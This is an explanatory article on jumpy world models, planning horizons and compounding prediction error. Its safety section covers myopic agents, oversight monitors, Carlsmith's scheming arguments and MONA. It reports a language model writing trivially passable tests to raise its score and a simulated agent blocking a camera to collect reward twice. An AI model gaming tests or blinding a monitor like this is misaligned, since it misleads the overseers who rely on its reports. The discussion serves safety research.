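# Jumpy world models and how much real time their plans cover

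## World models and planning by imagined rollout

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned program that predicts what will follow from an agent's actions. A planner uses the model to try out many courses of action, compares the predicted outcomes, and gives the agent the best one. An ordinary world model predicts one short time step at a time, while a jumpy world model covers many of those steps in a single prediction, so a plan that takes only a few predictions can reach far into the future.

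Researchers use the term "world model" for systems as different as video generators and robot controllers, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. For planning, we can define it narrowly as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns the next state.

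### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot has to get from a second-floor office to a loading bay at street level. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and which doors are open. At regular intervals it takes an *action*, such as a command to its motors. Each interval is a *primitive step*, the smallest unit of time at which the robot acts. A *reward* is a number that scores each state the robot reaches (say 1 at the loading bay and 0 everywhere else), and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

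The standard formal framework for planning with a world model is the *Markov decision process*. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) write it as $(S, A, P, \gamma)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so it doesn't matter how the robot reached that state. They leave the reward $r$ out of the tuple because the same agent should serve many tasks, each with its own reward.

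The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. It allows one to add up everything the agent can expect to earn if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r(S_{k+1})\Big].$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps in the future keeps about 37% of its weight, compared with less than 0.01% when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

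A real robot has no direct access to the state, only camera images and other sensor readings. The standard solution is to keep a running estimate of the hidden state and update it with every observation, and the Shanghai team starts its account of world models from this loop. Many planners use a cruder method, encoding the latest image or the latest few and treating the result as if it were the state.

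### The parts of a latent world model

An *encoder* does this compression. It turns an observation $o_t$ into a vector $z_t$, the *latent state*. A *predictor* then takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. A compact example comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, whose model has about 15 million parameters. Their encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, some 150,000 numbers, and returns 192:

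$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

The hat marks a prediction. Both parts learn from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the image that actually came next. An encoder could reduce this distance to zero by mapping every image to the same vector, but the predictions would then carry no information. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, avoids the problem by using an encoder that has already learned from video and keeping it frozen while the predictor trains on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm.

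The third part, the *decoder*, is optional and turns a latent state back into a picture. LeWorldModel uses it only as a diagnostic, not for planning. When a robot arm moves a cube, the decoded predictions preserve the layout of the scene and the cube's movement but lose the angle of the gripper.

Chaining the predictor gives a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states each computed from the one before. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines an N-step rollout as N successive applications of the predictor. *CARE-WM* (2026) contrasts this with training, in which the predictor works from encodings of real observations. After the first step of a planning rollout, the predictor works from its own output, so a mistake at one step can affect the next. V-JEPA 2's developers narrow this gap between training and planning a little by also training their predictor on two-step rollouts.

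### One planning cycle

Suppose the robot is standing in a corridor and its goal is a photograph of the far end. Image goals are common in this work because comparing two encodings requires no hand-written reward. With Maes and colleagues' settings, one cycle goes like this.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state $\hat{z}_1$ and the goal photograph into another, $z_g$.
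2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, each five predicted steps long.
3. The predictor rolls out every sequence from $\hat{z}_1$.
4. The planner scores each sequence by how far its last predicted state lies from the goal, $C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|_2^2$, where $H$ is the number of predicted steps. Lower is better.
5. It keeps the 30 best sequences, draws a fresh batch of 300 around them, and goes back to the rollouts. This repeats for up to 10 rounds, or 30 on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.
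6. The robot carries out the first actions of the resulting plan, takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call the whole loop *model predictive control* and were writing about its use in industrial processes in the 1970s, but using a learned model in the loop is new.

The score in step 4 contains no reward or discount factor. Of the predicted states, only the last affects the score. Planners differ in how they measure the distance. V-JEPA 2's planner sums absolute differences, while *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from the average squared difference over 256 image patches, each represented by 1,280 numbers.

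Steps 2 to 5 are the *cross-entropy method*, a general search procedure that needs only the ability to score a candidate. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every coordinate of every action. After each round it moves the mean to the average of the best candidates (the "elites") and resets the variance to theirs:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} a^{(i)}_{1:H}, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \mathrm{Var}_{i \in \text{elites}}\big(a^{(i)}_{1:H}\big).$$

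Suppose the corridor bends left. In the first round, the steering commands are spread evenly to either side of straight ahead, and most of the imagined robots end up against a wall. Most of the 30 that finish nearest the goal steered left, so the second round's commands are spread more narrowly around a left turn. After the last round, the planner returns the mean.

This is a brute-force method. On Push-T, 300 candidates over 30 rounds of five steps make 45,000 predicted steps for one plan. That is practical only because each step takes so little compute, and LeWorldModel finishes a plan in under a second. Larger models take longer. The V-JEPA 2 planner scores 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, looks a single step ahead, and needs 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. When its developers ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates video, it took four minutes per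 action with a tenth as many candidates. The extra candidates also helped V-JEPA 2 perform better. Its planner picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials, with pictures of the intermediate stages as goals, while the Cosmos planner never succeeded.

Maes and colleagues note that the method can miss the best plan by settling on a local optimum, and that it gets harder to apply as the space of actions grows. Some planners instead use gradients to adjust each action so that the final state moves closer to the goal. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) searches this way at every level of a stack of world models. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that this search takes 25 to 800 starting sequences per level and 30 to 90 rounds of adjustment, and replaces the rounds with a single pass through a network that proposes plans.

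### Open-loop and closed-loop execution

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the planner optimises $h$ actions, and the agent executes the first $k$ of them (with $k \le h$) before it observes and replans. *Open-loop* execution means acting on the plan without consulting new observations, whereas in *closed-loop* execution the planner revises the plan as new observations come in.

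The strictest closed loop has $k = 1$, meaning the agent replans after every predicted step. V-JEPA 2's arm does this, as do the mobile robots in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026). Their planner samples candidate paths from a simple model of how a wheeled vehicle can move, rolls each out for eight steps, executes one action and replans. LeWorldModel is near the other extreme. Its agent executes all five predicted steps before replanning, and because each one stands for a block of five primitive steps, it acts for 25 primitive steps from a single observation. In the Two-Room test, where the agent must go through a door into the next room, it is allowed 50 primitive steps in total, so it plans twice.

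Replanning discards the predicted state and starts again from an encoding of the real one, so errors from one cycle do not carry over into the next, although the predictor itself becomes no more accurate. If somebody shuts a door in the corridor, a robot that replans after every action ($k = 1$) can respond at its next action, while a robot in the middle of an open-loop stretch keeps walking. Replanning this often requires substantial computation, at 16 seconds per action.

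### The same journey in many steps or a few

If the robot acts four times a second and takes five minutes to get from the office to the loading bay, the whole trip is 1,200 primitive steps long. A rollout in primitive steps would apply the predictor 1,200 times. A *jump* is one predicted step that covers more than one primitive step, and the same trip fits into five jumps: leave the office (80 primitive steps), walk to the stairs (320), go down them (200), cross the lobby (440) and enter the bay (160). Both plans have the same *time span*, 1,200 primitive steps or 300 seconds between the start and the last predicted state, although the first contains 240 times as many imagined steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar robot to contrast "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" with the forces at a robot's joints. It points out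 that models of such longer behaviours cover the same stretch of future in fewer applications. LeWorldModel's predicted steps also count as jumps, though small ones, because each covers five primitive steps.

### From Dyna to the latent planners

Planning with a world model is a much older idea than deep learning. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. The phrase "world model" had appeared in machine learning by 1985, in the title of Sutton and Pinette's *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*.

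Around 1990 Richard Sutton combined learning, a world model and planning in a system called Dyna. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with four possible moves and a reward only at the goal. For every real move, the system could rehearse up to 100 imaginary ones using a model that predicted a single step. With 100 rehearsals it generally had the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, each trip added only one step to the route it had learned. Dyna used single imagined moves to improve a policy, rather than comparing sequences of actions as the planners above do. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* states that no planning comes between perception and action. Sutton's *TD Models* (1995) developed the theory of models that predict at a mixture of time scales. Its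 eventual aim was multi-level planning, but it covered only the prediction problem, and only for an agent whose behaviour stays fixed.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied the approach to video games played from pixels. In a car-racing game, an encoder reduced each frame to a latent state of 32 numbers, a recurrent network (one with a memory) predicted a probability distribution over the next latent state, and a controller with 867 parameters chose the action. The agent averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. A controller without access to the predictor's memory averaged 632 and wobbled on the corners. In a second game, about dodging fireballs, the controller was trained entirely inside the model's predictions and then worked in the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the paper as an homage to a design that Schmidhuber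 published in 1990, made practical by better tools. As in Dyna, the agent did not search ahead while playing. The later Dreamer systems also train a policy in imagination, and once training ends the policy runs without the world model.

The latent planners of 2025 and 2026 moved the search to the time when the agent chooses an action, so the agent keeps using its world model for as long as it acts. The same model can plan for a new goal without further training, because a goal is just another image to encode. V-JEPA 2 controlled a robot arm this way in two laboratories that were not in its robot training data. The newest planners also change how much time a predicted step covers. Farebrother and colleagues train a model to predict where a whole pre-trained policy will take the agent, then plan over sequences of policies rather than single actions. They credit the name "jumpy world models"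 to a 2024 work by Murphy. Zhang and colleagues use coarse models to set targets for finer ones, and each level's predicted step covers twice as much time as a step at the level below.

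## What "planning horizon" measures, and why some want it limited

An agent's planning horizon is roughly how far ahead it plans. Researchers use the phrase for several quantities, which can differ greatly in a planner that jumps. Some people who work on AI safety want to keep planning horizons short, but limiting one of these quantities can leave the others as large as before.

### Five quantities with one name

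Suppose the robot that crosses the building in five jumps works an eight-hour shift delivering parcels to the loading bay. It acts four times a second, and its discount factor is 0.999 per primitive step.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of imagined steps | Predicted steps in one rollout | 5 |
| Time span | Time from the start of the plan to its last predicted state | 1,200 primitive steps (5 minutes) |
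| Discount delay | Delay after which a reward keeps less than 1% of its weight | About 4,600 primitive steps (19 minutes) |
| Reach of the terminal value function | How far beyond the last predicted state the planner still takes rewards into account | Up to 19 minutes more |
| Length of pursuit | Time the agent goes on working towards one goal, however often it replans | 115,200 primitive steps (8 hours) |

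If every predicted step is one primitive step, the number of imagined steps equals the time span. The two can differ when a model jumps, because one predicted step can then cover more than one primitive step. A later section discusses whether a limit on the number of imagined steps (a *step cap*) still limits time for such a model.

The discount delay is a softer limit than a hard cut-off, and the 1% in the table is only a convention. A reward of 1,000 that arrives after 4,600 primitive steps still counts for about 10, so the robot would prefer it to an immediate reward of 5. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for training short-sighted agents, points out that a hard cut-off can give nearby rewards a high weight while guaranteeing that later ones have no influence.

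How long a system pursues a goal depends little on how far ahead each of its plans reaches. For example, V-JEPA 2 can carry a cup across a table by making a long series of one-step plans.

### Foresight from a terminal value function

A planner that adds up only the rewards within a rollout ignores everything that happens after the rollout ends. The usual remedy is a *terminal value function*, which the agent learns from experience and which estimates all the discounted reward still to come after the last predicted state. When choosing an action, the planner gets this estimate from a single evaluation, without simulating the steps that lead to the reward.

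Suppose the robot comes to a fork in the corridor. The loading bay is 1,200 primitive steps away by the left path and 1,500 by the right. A planner that imagines one primitive step looks only a quarter of a second ahead. The two futures it imagines are nearly identical and neither contains a reward, so it can't choose between them on that basis. But an accurate terminal value function returns about 0.30 for the state on the left ($0.999^{1199}$) and 0.22 for the state on the right ($0.999^{1499}$), so the planner goes left. By choosing this way at every step, the robot takes the shortest route to a place five minutes away. With a perfect value function, one-step planning is optimal. All the foresight comes from the value function, so counting imagined steps doesn't measure it.

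Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a planner of this kind into a safety system for simulated vehicles. A learned policy normally does the driving. Before each action, the system predicts the next state and simulates a backup policy, such as braking hard, to check that the vehicle could still get to safety from there. If it couldn't, a planner takes over and searches for the sequence of actions that maximizes

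$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}R(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^{n}Q(s_n,a_n),$$

using only states from which the backup policy would still work. The sum covers the rewards inside the rollout, and $Q$ is the terminal value function. In their illustration, a vehicle has to get around an obstacle, and the routes to the left and right earn similar rewards within the planning horizon. Beyond the horizon, on the right, there is a puddle that would cost the vehicle reward. The planner goes left because $Q$ takes the puddle into account.

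They also prove a bound on the loss from planning with a short rollout, assuming a deterministic world, a perfect model of it and a search that finds the best plan. If $Q$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the action chosen with an $n$-step rollout falls short of the best possible one by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma^{n}$. If $Q$ is exact, there is no loss even with a one-step rollout. Otherwise, a longer rollout tightens the bound, but slowly. At a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, going from one step to five lowers it by only 4%.

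The effect in practice was larger. Banerjee and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 on their hardest task, where the goal sits behind two thick circular walls that rotate around it, each with a small opening. The agent with horizon 1 did much worse than the one with horizon 5, earning less reward and needing more interventions from the safety system, even though its planner also had a $Q$-function. The agent with horizon 9 learned faster than the one with horizon 5 but ended up at the same level.

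For one task and one type of vehicle, the test suggests that a few imagined steps and a decent value function can eventually do as well as nearly twice as many steps. It doesn't show that one imagined step is enough. A learned $Q$-function is only as good as its training, and early on it was poor. Some agents got past both walls and then failed to head reliably for the goal in the middle. There is still a strong incentive to plan only a few steps, because the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the horizon. At horizon 5, planning already took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code.

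If a regulator had capped this planner at five imagined steps, the cap would have changed nothing about its ability to avoid the puddle.

### Holtman's short-horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes a well-specified case for limiting the horizon. Holtman's main worry is that a very powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal might achieve that goal perfectly and do a great deal of damage along the way. His general proposal is to have the agent work out the best action in a *planning world* that deliberately differs from the real one, and then perform the same action in reality.

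In the simplest version, the *short time horizon agent*, the planning world ends after $N$ time steps. The agent itself keeps acting indefinitely and replans at every step, always $N$ steps ahead. Holtman gives three reasons why this could make an agent safer.

1. The agent will never start a long-term project in which it invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than $N$ steps. This makes oversight easier, because people trying to work out where its actions are leading have less to foresee.
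2. It becomes easier to write a reward function that is safe enough. If the function takes the wrong view of some event that can only happen in the far future, the mistake has no immediate consequences for safety.
3. If humans and the agent ever ended up in an all-out fight, its short-sightedness would be a weakness that they could exploit.

All three reasons are about time, and Holtman's $N$ limits time because each step in the planning world stands for one step in the real world. At four steps a second, an $N$ of 20 covers five seconds. In a jumpy model, the same 20 steps could cover an afternoon, so the argument about long-term investments would no longer apply.

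The reasons for limiting the horizon also depend on the planner having no terminal value function. Suppose our robot passes a master key that takes ten primitive steps to pick up and will open useful doors a quarter of an hour later. If $N$ is 20 and the planner counts no reward beyond that, picking up the key wastes ten steps. If the developer adds a value function trained on past shifts, in which robots with keys later collected more reward, the planner can score taking the key higher while still simulating only 20 steps. A developer could do this to improve performance without changing $N$.

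$N$ also does not limit how long the agent pursues a goal. Holtman uses a separate interlock for that, which stops the agent after a fixed number of steps in case the people in charge can no longer stop it themselves.

A short horizon also makes some oversight harder. Elsewhere in the same work, Holtman suggests surrounding the agent's computer with sensors and checking the agent's planning world for early warnings. In the example, a monitor adds up the predicted probability of a break-in at each step from 50 to 500 steps ahead, so that a safety system can raise the alarm before anything has happened. An agent with an $N$ of 40 would make no predictions that far ahead, so this monitor would have no data to use.

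### The debate about myopic agents

The safety literature calls short-sighted agents *myopic*. One objection to relying on them is that a limit on explicit planning may not constrain the component that actually plans. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained only on immediate reward can still act sensibly over long periods. Their example is language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition.

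The essay illustrates the gap with a button that earns the agent 1 point in the current episode and costs it 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor in the previous episode was just like it and made the same choice. If both press, the current agent ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if neither does, it ends up with 0. An agent convinced by this reasoning will give up the 1 point, which benefits its successor even though it cares nothing about the successor. The essay also observes that for any sequence of actions, some myopic goal would produce it, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

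The button argument applies to agents that reason about copies of themselves, and a planner that scores 300 random action sequences does nothing like that. The worry about hidden planning is more relevant here, because a network that proposes whole plans, like the one in WARP-JEPA, can learn in training which early moves help much later. The policy that carries out a jump can learn this too. A step cap limits only the number of steps in a rollout, so it doesn't restrict what the network or the policy has learned.

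Another objection is that useful work needs long plans. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* that people want things like the highest possible company profit a year from now, and will be tempted to train AIs that pursue them. Even ordinary safety training covers distant outcomes, since a lab wants its model to refuse to help with a bomb whether the bomb is meant for tomorrow or for ten years from now.

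Carlsmith replies that an AI can help with a long-term goal without having one. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step as things develop. The AI cares only about the reward you give for each suggestion. If you can recognize good suggestions that you couldn't have thought of yourself, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. Its predictions may reach a year ahead, even though it cares about nothing beyond your next rating. Similarly, much safety research, such as looking for bugs or running short experiments, doesn't seem to require an AI with long-term goals.

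The argument holds only as long as people can check the steps, and Carlsmith accepts that they may not be able to for some tasks. Carlsmith has three other doubts: developers may lack the control to give an AI only short-term goals, somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one, and systems trained directly on long-term goals may perform better. The last seems hardest to answer, since it applies even if everything else works. Carlsmith still thinks the short-term approach can be quite a bit safer, but thinks people might well train long-term optimizers anyway.

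MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") turns a version of this reply into a training method. Training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, so the overseer provides the foresight. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a simulated agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and it became more likely to do so as its optimization horizon grew longer.

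Two of the team's warnings apply to planners with world models. First, the overseer has to judge whether an action looks promising without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model play out the rest of the task and used the result as the approval, the cheating came back. A long rollout in an accurate world model also shows how things turn out, so approval based on such rollouts could restore the incentives that the short horizon removed. Second, MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so each step has to be small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous within it. A jump that covers an hour is a large step by this standard.

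An agent trained with MONA would have trouble learning a good move that no overseer would have approved of. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Horizons in legislation and in benchmarks

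Holtman's proposal at least has a unit, unlike a prominent legislative proposal from September 2026. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to outlaw, among other things, AI systems capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The sponsors' summary mentions planning but gives no length for the plan, in steps or in time. This avoids the problem of choosing the wrong unit, but it leaves an inspector with nothing to measure.

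Planning horizon is different from the much better-known "time horizon" that the evaluation organization METR reports for AI models. METR's number is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour time horizon may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes, possibly without any explicit rollout. A system that plans a whole day ahead can still fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes.

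## Prediction error as an unplanned limit on planning, and how jumps lift it

Before Holtman proposed short planning horizons as a safety measure in 2021, developers of world models were already keeping rollouts short because prediction errors can build up until the last predicted state is useless. This limited how far ahead planners could look, although nobody had designed the limit as a safeguard. Jumps loosen it by shortening the chain of predictions.

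### How errors build up

Suppose a model's error in a single step is never more than $\epsilon$, and the world never multiplies the distance between two nearby states by more than $L$ per step. $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, is a property of the world, not of the model. Two marbles that start close together in a bowl both settle at the bottom, so the distance between them shrinks and $L$ is below 1. On a ridge, they may roll down opposite sides, so $L$ is above 1.

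Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive how far a rollout can drift under these assumptions. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted state and the true one after $k$ steps. The next step adds a new mistake of at most $\epsilon$, and the world stretches the existing gap by at most $L$:

$$e_{k+1} \le \epsilon + L\,e_k.$$

The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0 = 0$. This gives $e_1 \le \epsilon$, then $e_2 \le \epsilon(1+L)$, then $e_3 \le \epsilon(1+L+L^2)$, and after $K$ steps

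$$e_K \le \epsilon\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}L^i = \begin{cases}K\epsilon & \text{if } L=1,\\[4pt] \epsilon\,\dfrac{L^K-1}{L-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound works out as follows.

| $L$ | 5 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The kind of world the robot is in makes little difference over five steps but an enormous one over 50. Li and colleagues expect $L$ to be above 1 in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left may miss the cup, which changes everything that follows.

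The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how large the error will actually be. It allows for a model that makes the largest possible mistake at every step, in the most damaging direction, with errors always growing at the fastest possible rate. Real mistakes partly cancel out. They also can't grow forever, since a robot in a room ten metres wide can't be further than that from where the model puts it, as long as the model keeps it in the room. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a model that chained short predictions of a simulated cheetah's movements had a mean squared error of 1.86 after 16 steps, 1.72 after 100 and 1.79 after 200.

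The actual error can also exceed the bound a developer calculates in practice. The derivation needs $\epsilon$ to hold in every state, but developers measure a model's error on recorded data, and a rollout can reach states unlike any in the recordings. Planning makes this more likely because a planner that compares 300 candidates picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which may look good only because the model is wrong about it.

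### Why rollouts stayed short

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) describes two early responses to compounding error. Erik Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014) trained models on predictions several steps long. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner and colleagues, 2019) kept rollouts short. Many later planners did both, and replanned often to correct the remaining errors.

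Another reason was that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each moment, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and $10^{50}$ sequences of fifty.

When each predicted step is short, these choices also keep the time span short. For the office robot, a rollout of five primitive steps would cover only 1.25 seconds.

### Predicting the endpoint directly

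A model can avoid the chain by predicting the endpoint directly. It takes the current state and all $K$ actions, and returns the state $K$ steps later in a single pass. This is a jump, although the planner still has to choose every primitive action within it. If the prediction is never wrong by more than $\delta_K$, then $\delta_K$ is also the bound on the final error. Direct prediction has the better guarantee whenever

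$$\delta_K < \epsilon\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}L^i.$$

For 50 steps and an $L$ of 1.1, the single long prediction could have 1,000 times the error of a one-step prediction and still have the tighter bound. With an $L$ of 1, it could have only 50 times the error.

However, the longer map is harder to learn. The model has to capture in a single prediction everything that 50 actions can do to the world, including collisions and detours along the way, so $\delta_K$ may itself grow quickly with $K$. Li and colleagues say that jumps relocate the difficulty of long predictions but don't eliminate it.

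Errors also compound when a planner chains several jumps. If it covers the 50 steps in five jumps of ten, the world can still amplify an early error by up to $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ per jump. The five jumps have a lower worst-case error bound than the 50 single steps if each jump's error is less than about 0.16, or 16 times the one-step error. Jumping gives the model fewer chances to introduce errors, but it doesn't make an unstable world less sensitive to them.

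### How well direct prediction works

Li and colleagues built a *Direct Prediction World Model* (DPWM) to find out how low the error of long predictions can go. One network compresses the action sequence into a vector, and another combines this vector with the current state to predict the endpoint. The training sequences ranged from 1 to 100 steps.

They compared it with two models that build long predictions out of short ones. ADM, the "any-step dynamics model", learned from sequences of at most three steps. MoSim has some rigid-body physics built in. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted endpoint for a simulated humanoid moving under a skilled policy with some random stretches mixed in.

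| Steps ahead | DPWM | MoSim | ADM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 9.25 | 28.52 |
| 100 | 5.78 | 17.49 | 49.46 |
| 200 | 7.78 | 20.43 | 51.05 |

At 100 steps, DPWM's error is about a third of MoSim's and an eighth of ADM's. But MoSim was more accurate than DPWM at 200 steps for a randomly moving cheetah (an error of 0.32 against 0.51) and over the first 16 steps for a randomly moving one-legged hopper. In four of the eight settings, however, MoSim's rollouts became numerically unstable before step 200 and gave no usable prediction.

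Much of DPWM's success comes from its training rather than from making the prediction in one pass. Li and colleagues retrained ADM, which still processes actions one at a time, on sequences of up to 100 steps. On a rescaled version of the humanoid test, its error at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to DPWM's 0.27, while its error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34. So a step-by-step model can learn to predict the distant future fairly well if trained to do so, though its next-step predictions get worse. Direct prediction makes such training practical, because training through an ordinary rollout takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable as the rollout gets longer.

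Li and colleagues tested DPWM only on prediction and did not use it to control anything. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) does use its model for planning. It adapts LeWorldModel, whose plans consist of five predicted steps, each covering a block of five primitive steps. The new model predicts the state after the first block of actions, after the first two blocks, and so on up to all five, each time directly from the current state. It therefore needs only one round of prediction to score a plan, instead of five in a row.

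Average success on four tasks rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, and total planning time fell by about half. Prediction error over 50 primitive steps was lower on every task and grew more slowly. The new model needed a chain of only two predictions to cover those 50 steps, while the original needed ten.

Gao and Xu also tried keeping the original design and lengthening its predicted step from 5 primitive steps to 25. Success dropped to 71.0%, which shows how much harder the longer jump is to learn. Their own design did much better, partly because its training also checks the predictions for the intermediate states. Without these checks, its success was 84.5%, slightly below the original design's.

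In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit when they ran both planners themselves. The original succeeded in 82.4% of trials and Gao and Xu's version in 83.3%. Their own planner, Fast-JEPA, uses a network to propose a plan and then searches for improvements close to it. It succeeded in 96.3% of trials when it scored candidates by direct prediction and in 96.1% when it used step-by-step rollouts. The main benefit of direct prediction was speed, as it cut the time per plan from 20.5 to 10.8 milliseconds. Removing the proposed plan reduced success to 68.2%. On these short tasks, then, compounding error barely reduced the planner's success rate, and a good starting point for the search mattered far more.

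*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares a fine and a coarse model on recordings of real robot arms. To predict two seconds ahead, the fine model needed up to 16 chained predictions, while the coarse model, which the full system uses to set subgoals, made a single prediction. The fine model was more accurate for the first second, but the coarse model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. This is the trade-off from the inequality above, in which one long prediction has more error than one short prediction but less than a long enough chain of short ones.

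### When direct prediction loses

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out the trade-off exactly for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise. They compared three ways to learn a forecast:

- a one-step model that learns from one-step predictions
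- a one-step model that learns from whole rollouts
- a direct model with separate coefficients for each distance into the future

If the current observation contains everything that matters for the future, then with enough data the errors of all three models shrink in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. The ordinary one-step model has the smallest error and the direct model the largest, and the gap between them widens as the forecast gets longer. The direct model has more coefficients to estimate. For a five-step forecast in the test system, where a state consists of two numbers and an action of one, it has 70, whereas the one-step model has 6 and reuses them at every step.

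The order reverses if the observation leaves out part of the state. For example, a single photograph of a ball shows where it is but not how fast it is moving. A model that treats the photograph as the full state will be wrong about the dynamics however much data it gets, and a rollout repeats this mistake at every step. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' examples, any disturbance eventually fades by about 10% per step, but the one-step model learns a rate of 1%. A direct model also lacks the missing information, but it fits each distance separately, so its remaining error is never larger than the one-step model's and can be much smaller.

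The first of these results is compatible with a theorem that seems to contradict it, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models*. The theorem covers models whose predictions respond linearly to small corrections of the actions. Multiplying out a recursive model of this kind gives a direct one, so the direct models include all the recursive ones, and the best direct model never has a larger error than the best recursive one. The theorem compares the best model in each class, whereas Somalwar and colleagues study how close a developer gets to that model with limited data, in which case having more models to choose from is a disadvantage.

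Planners that work from camera images often lack part of the state, so this theory gives some reason to expect direct prediction to suit them. The theory is less useful for predicting when neural networks will do well. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models received the full positions and velocities of the simulated bodies, and the direct model still did better in most long-range comparisons. This may be because a neural network can be systematically wrong about complicated dynamics even when it receives the whole state, or because the models compared with DPWM had trained only on short predictions.

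### Is error what limits planning?

Compounding error could explain why planners fail to reach distant goals. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this explanation on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object into place.

The *rollout length* $K$ is the number of steps the planner predicts. The *target distance*, which we call $D$, is how many steps ahead the target lies in an expert demonstration. With $K = 5$ and $D = 20$, the planner predicts five steps towards a target twenty steps away and scores candidates by how close they get to it. Each of these steps covers two primitive steps.

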